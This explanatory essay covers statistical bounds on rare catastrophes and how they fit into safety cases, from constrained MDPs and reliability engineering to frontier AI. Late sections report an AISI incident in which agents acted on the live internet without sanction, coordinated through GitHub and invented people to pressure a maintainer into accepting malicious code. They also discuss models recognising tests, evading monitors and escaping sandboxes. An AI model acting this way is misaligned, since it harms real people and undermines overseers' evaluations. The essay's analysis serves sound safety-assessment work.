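If each of the 1,000 adjustments has at most a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of one during the whole stay is at most 1,000 times that, or 0.001. This is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the adjustments are independent. If they are independent and each has exactly that chance, the chance for the stay is 0.0009995. If catastrophes come in runs of 100 consecutive adjustments, it is about 0.00001.

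A hospital with a limit of 0.001 per stay could therefore allow each of 1,000 steps a risk of one in a million. However, equal shares can leave most of the limit unused. Suppose only the first adjustment after surgery is dangerous, and the only way to make it safer is to leave the patient in more pain. Equal shares would limit that adjustment to a risk of one in a million, even though the other 999 adjustments would not use their shares.

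Ono and colleagues, whose simulated Mars landings were described earlier, limit only the sum of the risks across steps. Their method adds an adjustable penalty for every step that ends in failure, then works backwards from the last step to find the policy with the lowest expected total, penalties included. The policy can therefore use the permitted risk wherever it is most useful, for example to steer through a narrow gap between obstacles.

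The sum can still overstate the probability of failure, because it counts an episode with two failures twice. If failures at different steps are independent, the excess is on the order of the limit squared. With a limit of 0.001, that is less than one in a million. Ono and colleagues checked this by running each policy 10,000 times on a simulated map with 50 steps.

| Failures allowed per 10,000 runs | Failures predicted by summing the step risks | Failures in simulation |
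|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 870 | 805 |
| 100 | 95 | 81 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 |

The 6 failures in the last row are compatible with a true frequency of up to about 12 in 10,000, which is above the limit, so they do not show that this policy meets it. The evidence for that is the calculated sum, which is reliable because the method uses the exact probabilities. Adding a flag would remove the double counting but double the number of states, and the Mars problem already had four million at each step.

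### Learning a policy from experience

Geibel and Wysotzki deal with the case in which nobody knows the probabilities. Their algorithm learns two estimates from simulated or real episodes, the expected reward and the probability of reaching an error state. It then looks for the policy that maximises

weight × expected reward − probability of an error state

The weight starts at zero, so the algorithm first looks for the safest policy and checks whether any policy seems to meet the limit. It then raises the weight in small steps, learning a new policy each time, until the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

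If rewards and risks have the same discount factor, raising the weight is equivalent to lowering the penalty K for a catastrophe. As described earlier, the search can therefore miss policies that are best under a limit but not under any penalty. Geibel and Wysotzki call the method heuristic and say that its solution is generally suboptimal. They also exclude policies that choose actions at random, partly to keep behaviour predictable. They cite a result that a problem with one constraint, one starting state and equal discount factors has an optimal policy that randomises between two actions in at most one state.

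They tested the algorithm on a tank that feeds a chemical plant. The controller had to keep the outflow close to a target for 16 steps, while random inflows could push the tank level out of its permitted range. They compared the results with those of Li and colleagues, who had solved the same problem analytically by assuming normally distributed inflows. The table gives the squared deviation from the target outflow, so lower is better.

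| Method | Limit of 20% on leaving the range | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, outflows respond to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The responsive controller did best, but it had information that Li and colleagues' method did not use. When the outflows were fixed in advance, learning did better under the looser limit and worse under the stricter one.

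Geibel and Wysotzki also tried an algorithm that guards against unusually low rewards. It held the outflow at the target at every level of caution they set. That policy earns the highest possible reward every time, so its reward has no variance, but it does nothing to keep the tank within its range. A method that measures risk by how much the reward varies can therefore fail to prevent a catastrophe that doesn't affect the reward.

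The learned policies come with no guarantee in advance, but engineers can estimate a policy's risk after training. For a rare catastrophe, the hospital could test the finished policy on fresh episodes, as it would any other model.

### A bound for every policy at once

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (September 2026) gives a guarantee before any such test, for harm that builds up over an episode. For example, each step could be scored from 0 to 1 by how far the patient's oxygen has fallen, and a catastrophe would be a discounted total score above some threshold. Alpha is the limit on the probability of exceeding that threshold.

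The state now includes the remaining budget instead of a flag. The algorithm rounds the starting budget down and every charge up, so any rounding error makes the test stricter. It also stops counting charges once discounting has made them negligible.

If the transition probabilities were known, the probability of exceeding the budget would follow from a backward calculation. At the last step it is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. At each earlier step it is the average of the values for the possible next states. Since the probabilities are unknown, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

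1. For every state and action, it draws n next states from a simulator and forms a set of plausible probabilities, which can include next states that never appeared in the sample.
2. For a given policy, it repeats the backward calculation with the worst plausible probabilities at each step, which gives an upper bound on the chance of exceeding the budget.
3. Among the policies whose bound is below alpha by a set margin, it chooses the one with the highest estimated reward. If there are none, it returns "unresolved".

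The uncertainty is about the transitions, not the policies, so the same sets of probabilities apply to every policy. Listing every policy and applying the earlier formula for a finite list of models, ln(M/delta)/alpha, would require far more episodes. With 100 states, 3 actions, 100 budget levels and 1,000 steps, the natural logarithm of the number of possible policies is about 11 million, so the formula would give about 11 million times 1/alpha episodes.

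The algorithm's policy meets the limit with high probability. Its expected reward is also within epsilon of the best available from policies that pass the rounded test with a margin of rho, apart from any error in the optimisation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of simulated transitions this takes is

S × A × (H³/epsilon² + H/rho²)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the effective number of steps, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. The paper proves that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

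For a rare catastrophe, the second term dominates. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, a rho of half that and an H of 100, it comes to 40 billion transitions for each state and action. Estimating the reward to within 0.5, out of a possible 100, takes only about 4 million. The lower bound as stated is a worst case over problems with any limit, including limits near one half, so it does not rule out a method designed for rare events that needs much less data, as the relative bounds did for single decisions.

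The guarantee also requires that each action lead to only a small number of possible next states, and that the hospital know that number. It needs a planner that can solve the constrained optimisation, too. The paper doesn't show that this can be done in a reasonable time.

A second algorithm in the paper gradually improves a randomised policy instead of using the planner. It may settle on a policy that is far from the best, so it ends with a safety test on fresh episodes. For the same limit and margin, at 95% confidence, the paper's formula for this test requires about 3 billion episodes. With an exact binomial test, a policy whose probability of catastrophe is half the limit would have a 90% chance of passing with about 255,000 episodes.

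The main experiment used a simulated power grid with a battery and a 15% limit on the probability of excessive overloads. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the algorithm chose the best policy in all 60 trials. A rival method limited the expected cost tightly enough to guarantee the same 15% limit. It found no acceptable policy with up to 10,000 samples, and even with perfect knowledge its reward would have been 0.2% lower. The experiment supports limiting the probability directly, but a 15% limit is too high to show how well this works for rare events.

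### Safety over long horizons

Other work extends a guarantee for one step to a whole sequence. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) assume that engineers know exactly how a system responds to a disturbance but not how likely each disturbance is. They look for a barrier function, a score that is never positive outside the safe region. If every disturbance leaves a positive score positive, a system that starts with a positive score never leaves the safe region.

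Requiring the barrier condition to hold for every possible disturbance may leave no usable barrier function. Wu and colleagues therefore require it only for a random sample of disturbances, and use the scenario approach or VC dimension to bound the chance that a new disturbance breaks it. If their procedure accepts a barrier function, then, with a stated confidence over the random sample, the system stays safe for a stated number of steps with at least a stated probability.

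A guarantee of this kind doesn't automatically hold over an unlimited number of steps. If each step independently carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, a system has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10 million.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) shows that a system has some chance of staying safe forever, from at least one starting state, if and only if its safe region contains a robust invariant set. This is a set of states that no possible sequence of disturbances can push the system out of. The result holds when the system responds continuously, the safe region and the range of disturbances are closed and bounded, and disturbances close to any value in that range have positive probability.

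Their method first computes such a set, which requires knowing the range of the disturbances but not their probabilities. It then uses sampled disturbances to certify that the system will probably reach the set within a fixed number of steps without leaving the safe region. The system risks leaving the safe region only before it reaches the set. For the sedation pump, this would require a condition from which no possible disturbance could endanger the patient, and such a condition may not exist.

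### Staying safe while learning

A policy can be safe when training ends even though training caused many catastrophes. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that Geibel's method learns the risk by visiting error states repeatedly, and gives car collisions, helicopter crashes and bankruptcies as examples of such states. Visiting error states is harmless in an accurate simulator, but not if the hospital trains the pump on patients.

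Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, avoid exceeding the cost limit during learning by starting from a policy known to be strictly within it. Their algorithm uses only that policy until it has enough data to certify others. It adds an allowance for uncertainty to each candidate's estimated cost and considers only candidates that remain within the limit. It also adds an allowance to the estimated reward, which favors policies with less certain estimates.

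With high probability, every policy the algorithm uses meets the limit. The total reward lost through learning grows like the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. If the hospital knows the expected cost of a strictly safe policy but not the policy itself, another algorithm in the paper keeps the total violation below a fixed ceiling. In that total, however, episodes with policies inside the limit can offset episodes with policies outside it.

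"Zero violation" means that the expected cost of each episode stays within the limit. If the cost comes from the flag, this expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe, so catastrophes can still happen as often as the limit allows.

The method also learns extremely slowly when the limit is this small. Suppose there are only 10 steps, 10 states and 2 actions, and the known policy's risk is half the limit. The allowance for uncertainty is so large that the algorithm would use only the known policy for more than 10 quadrillion episodes. This would be safe, but in practice the hospital would never learn a better policy.

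### Asking for help

A learner without a known safe policy could ask for help from someone who has one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can either act or ask a mentor, who shows it the right action for the current case. At each step, an action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the learner never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout minus the learner's own.

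Here the total regret must approach zero, which is a stricter standard than in most learning theory, where only the average regret per step must do so. A learner that made 1,000 fatal mistakes in a million steps would do well by the average standard.

Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor takes in one case is nearly as safe in similar cases. They prove that even then, if the share of steps on which a learner asks for help approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. Such a learner faces almost certain catastrophe in some environments where the mentor is perfectly safe.

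To see why, suppose each case is a number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 sections. One coin flip per section fixes which of two actions is safe there. The wrong action adds a risk of catastrophe that averages 1 in 40,000. A learner that asks for help 1,000 times in a million steps learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake is nearly harmless, but together they leave the learner with a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

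The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the cases can force on the best possible learner. This condition is stricter than a finite VC dimension. Cutoffs on one measurement have VC dimension 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep choosing cases closer to the true cutoff. A finite VC dimension is enough if each case comes from a distribution that isn't too concentrated, which prevents an adversary from choosing cases that precisely.

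Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero. It limits the number of mistakes by keeping a weight for each candidate policy, asking for help at random times, and lowering the weights of the policies that disagree with the mentor. It also limits the risk from each mistake by asking for help whenever the current case is unlike every earlier case in which the mentor took the proposed action.

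The rates depend heavily on how many measurements describe each case. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret with one measurement is about 0.01 and the learner asks for help on 10% of steps. With ten measurements, the regret is about 0.5 and the learner asks on 72% of steps. The guarantee also only compares the learner with its mentor, so if the mentor sometimes harms patients, the learner may harm them just as often.

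## What does a frequency bound leave out of a safety certificate?

A bound on p, the catastrophe frequency, covers how often a catastrophe happens on cases like those in the test. A safety certificate also requires an argument about how bad a catastrophe could be and how many times people will use the system, and it requires showing that the test resembled real use and would have revealed a catastrophe.

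### Small disasters and enormous ones

Suppose nurses at a hospital prepare each dose by hand, and on 1 day in 10,000 a lethal error kills one patient. The hospital then buys a machine that prepares doses in batches. Lethal errors now occur on 1 day in 20,000, but each one kills 500 people. If each day counts as one case, the machine halves the catastrophe frequency but multiplies the expected deaths by 250.

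The hospital can partly repair this by setting limits at several levels of severity:

| Deaths in one day | Highest frequency allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100 million |

Together these also limit the expected number of deaths. If S is the severity of a case, then

E[S] = ∫ P(S > s) ds, for s from 0 to infinity

Deaths come in whole numbers, so the integral is the sum P(S ≥ 1) + P(S ≥ 2) + P(S ≥ 3) and so on. A day with three deaths counts in the first three terms, so it adds three. If the hospital has 1,000 patients, the first limit covers 9 terms, the second 90 and the third 901. Together they bound expected deaths at about 0.001 per day, or one per 1,000 days. With only the first limit, the bound would be 0.1 per day.

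The calculation depends on the maximum of 1,000. Above the highest level, the allowed frequency stays at 1 in 100 million no matter how many people die. For a system that could kill all 8 billion people alive, the third limit would permit 80 expected deaths a day.

Nuclear engineers use a continuous version of such a table, called a frequency-consequence curve, on which the allowed frequency of an accident falls as its consequences grow. The steepness of the curve determines whether it limits expected deaths. If the allowed frequency of accidents with s or more deaths is c/s, every tenfold increase in the maximum possible death toll adds about 2.3c to the bound on expected deaths, so the bound grows without limit. If the allowed frequency is c/s², the bound is at most 2c, however many people an accident could kill.

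Testing can't confirm the far end of either curve. Confirming a limit of 1 in 100 million requires at least about 300 million days without such a disaster. Conditional value at risk accounts for severity, but an estimate from a sample leaves out disasters that didn't occur in it. A physical cap may be more convincing. If the machine holds only enough of the drug to kill 40 people, the hospital doesn't need statistics to rule out 500 deaths from one batch.

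### From one use to a million

Risk builds up over many uses just as it does over the steps of a sequence. If a million uses each carry an independent one-in-a-million risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. To keep that chance at 1%, the limit per use must be about one in 100 million.

The 63% figure assumes that deaths are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of at least one death could be anywhere from one in a million to 100%. At the low end, the software has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fault that kills every patient. At the high end, it kills exactly one patient in every million, at an unpredictable point. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but in the first, either all million patients die or none do. A shared cause can therefore make a catastrophe less likely but much larger, and a limit on p doesn't distinguish between the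 two cases.

Shared causes also weaken the evidence from tests. Suppose the hospital has records of 3 million doses without a death, prepared in 3,000 batches of 1,000, and a contaminated batch would kill everyone who received it. The records then contain only 3,000 independent observations, so they support a limit of about 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a million. If the danger instead comes from software updates, and every test used the same version, the hospital has in effect observed one update.

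### When real cases differ from the test

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the distance between test conditions and use is 0.001, the catastrophe frequency in use can exceed the frequency in testing by up to 0.001. A model that met a limit of one death per million patients in testing could then kill 1,001 per million in use. This could happen at a hospital where 1 patient in 1,000 takes a second drug that no test patient took, and the combination is always lethal. The hospital's patients and the test patients could be almost identical in age, weight and diagnosis.

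A stronger assumption gives a more useful result. If no kind of case is more than W times as common in use as it was in the test, then no kind of death is either, so p rises by a factor of at most W. With W at 10, a hospital that wants a limit of one in a million can test for a limit of one in 10 million, which takes ten times as many clean cases. The assumption fails for the second drug at every finite W, because no test patient took it.

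"Kind of case" has to include everything that affects the outcome. If a supplier doubles the concentration of the drug, the patients stay the same but the lethal volume halves. A comparison of patient records would give W as 1 and miss the danger.

Attackers also violate the assumption that inputs are drawn at random, because they choose their own. If one prompt in a billion gets past a language model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

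A system can also end up doing a new kind of task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and then restored limited access.

Some guarantees don't depend on how common each case is. Samari and colleagues distinguish statistical guarantees from those based on Lipschitz continuity, which limits how quickly a system's behaviour can change. Suppose the dose for a tested patient is 5 milligrams below the lethal one, and this margin shrinks by at most 1 milligram for each unit of difference between patients. Everyone less than 5 units from that patient is then safe, however rare they are. But testing every combination of ten values for each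 of ten measurements takes 10 billion tests, and someone has to justify the limit on how fast the margin shrinks.

### Catastrophes that the test does not record

A clean record may only mean that nobody noticed the deaths. If reviewers recognise a share r of the deaths that a model causes, then n cases without a recorded death support only

p ≤ ln(1/delta) / (r × n)

If reviewers recognise only half of drug deaths (r = 50%), 30,000 clean records support a limit of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The hospital also has to estimate r. If it gives the reviewers ten records of known drug deaths and they recognise all ten, r could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The deaths that reviewers miss in practice are probably also harder to spot than those in the test. For some deaths r is zero. If the drug causes fatal liver damage after a year and the hospital follows patients for only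 30 days, no number of clean records can put a limit on how often this happens.

Reviewers can also make a safe model hard to certify by wrongly blaming it for deaths. If they do this in 1 of every 10,000 cases, a harmless model will appear to cause about 300 deaths in 3 million cases. The hospital would need a second, more reliable check on each of those deaths.

The same formula applies to a model that behaves safely whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, only the other 10% provide evidence about real use, so r is 10%, and 30,000 clean tests support a limit of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the tests support no limit. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under OpenAI's training guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress.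 Such a threshold could keep r above a minimum, but only if developers can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced these problems long before language models existed. A commonly quoted target for life-critical systems is one failure per billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 34 years, if the copies don't share a fault that only time or an unusual event would expose.

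A Bayesian calculation is equally discouraging. If all failure rates seem equally plausible at first, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + u) chance of running for another u hours without failing. After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is only one half. A prior that favors low failure rates would give a higher chance, but the added confidence would come from whatever justified the prior.

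Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability at this level. One of the two workarounds they considered was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as engineers fix faults. They found that these models still required excessive testing.

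The other was redundancy, in which two teams write separate programs for the same task, so that a disaster requires both to fail at once. If each program fails on 1 input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 input in 100 million. But if 1% of the inputs that defeat one program also defeat the other, both fail on 1 in a million, a hundred times as often. To rule this out by experiment, engineers would need about 300 million runs without a joint failure, as many as they would need to test the pair directly. In a companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

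In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini also wrote about the limits of validating ultra-dependable software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their work alongside IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

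According to a NASA web page for which Butler was the responsible official, if nobody can measure such reliability, developers have no choice but to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. Developers then face the problem of writing the right specification instead of a statistical problem. A proof that a dosing program never exceeds the lethal dose needs a formula for that dose, and the proof is only as reliable as the formula. Samari and colleagues note that when engineers have to learn a system's equations from data, the mismatch between those equations and the real system is difficult to quantify. A failed search for a proof isn't evidence of danger, because the method may have missed a proof that exists.

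Engineers can also demand less of the software, for example by adding a mechanical stop that prevents the pump from delivering a lethal volume. The software then has to handle only the cases that the stop does not cover.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was giving AI agents a difficult hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. The exercise used seven models, but nine of the ten affected runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

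If the runs were independent, the exact binomial calculation would give these upper bounds, each at 95% confidence:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 13% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 6.6% |

The row for all seven is the least useful, because it depends on how often AISI happened to run each model.

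The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, most of which came from a single sustained effort by one agent. A fresh set of 122 runs, with nothing left over from earlier agents, might therefore produce far fewer affected runs, or it might produce more if an agent left instructions in the first run instead of a later one.

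The bounds also apply only to the conditions of the test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people or misusing the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, although other agents broke the rules with correct instructions. AISI says that it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It also doesn't know to what extent the agents thought the scenario was fictional, and they might behave better if they knew that real people were involved.

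AISI discovered this because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. It then reviewed every run with software and human experts, and is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. Until the audit is finished, those evaluations are weak evidence that earlier agents behaved well. A developer who needs a clean record to get a certificate would have a reason not to investigate this thoroughly, much as the builder in Blau's dilemma would pay to avoid a forecast.

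The count of 10 also gives little information about severity. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, so a count of harmful runs would be 0 out of 122. That supports an upper bound of 2.4% per run, which would still allow 24,000 harmful runs in a million. The zero count also leaves out AISI's judgement that several attempts came close to succeeding and failed only because people were vigilant.

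### The place of a bound in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries and apply it to advanced AI.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover training but not deployment. They call for a written dissent by someone who looks for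 holes in the argument (卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*). Each senior reviewer can veto the training run, and the developer must have a plan to pause training if a new problem undermines the case.

A frequency bound could support one step of such an argument. It is most useful for events common enough to measure, and a safety case can break a rare catastrophe into such events:

p = P(attempt) × P(safeguards fail, given an attempt)

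Suppose an agent completes 3,700 ordinary tasks without attempting anything dangerous, and the safeguards stop all of 3,700 staged attempts. With 97.5% confidence in each case, the agent makes a dangerous attempt in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the safeguards miss at most 1 in 1,000 attempts. Together, these limits put p at no more than one in a million with 95% confidence, using 7,400 tests instead of 3 million. Fewer tests are needed because the safeguards are tested only on dangerous cases, but this requires a new assumption, that real attempts are no harder to stop than staged ones. The assumption could fail because a capable agent might wait until the safeguards are weak.

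The attempt rate determines how reliable the safeguards must be. At a rate of 13.5%, the upper bound from AISI's test, the safeguards could fail on no more than 1 attempt in 135,000 if p is to stay below one in a million.

Blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, makes a related criticism of OpenAI's guidelines. He most wants them to count an incident from the moment a model intends or attempts harm, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This makes statistical sense because attempts are more common than successes, so a test of a given size can measure them more precisely.

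OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. As with separately written programs, multiplying the layers' failure rates is safe only if the layers fail independently, and a model clever enough to escape a sandbox may also be able to hide from a monitor. The safety case therefore needs the monitor's failure rate on attempts that have already escaped the sandbox. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, and any successful escapes would be good test cases for the monitor.

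Outside assessors have begun to examine claims of this kind. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026 for assessments to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models have attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. If Apollo finds no attempts, the zero-event bound can put an upper limit on how often they occur, but only if someone would have noticed an attempt. Apollo will therefore also assess whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. It will examine two further claims, that training did not reward subversion and that strong adversarial tests do not provoke it. Both bear on whether a clean record would hold in new situations.

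Doubts about the assumptions limit how much a tighter bound can achieve. Suppose tests put p at 1 in a billion, but reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the tests were unrepresentative and that p is really 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of a catastrophe on the next use is then about 1 in 100,000. Running a thousand times as many clean tests of the same kind would barely change that figure, but halving the reviewers' doubt about the tests would halve it.
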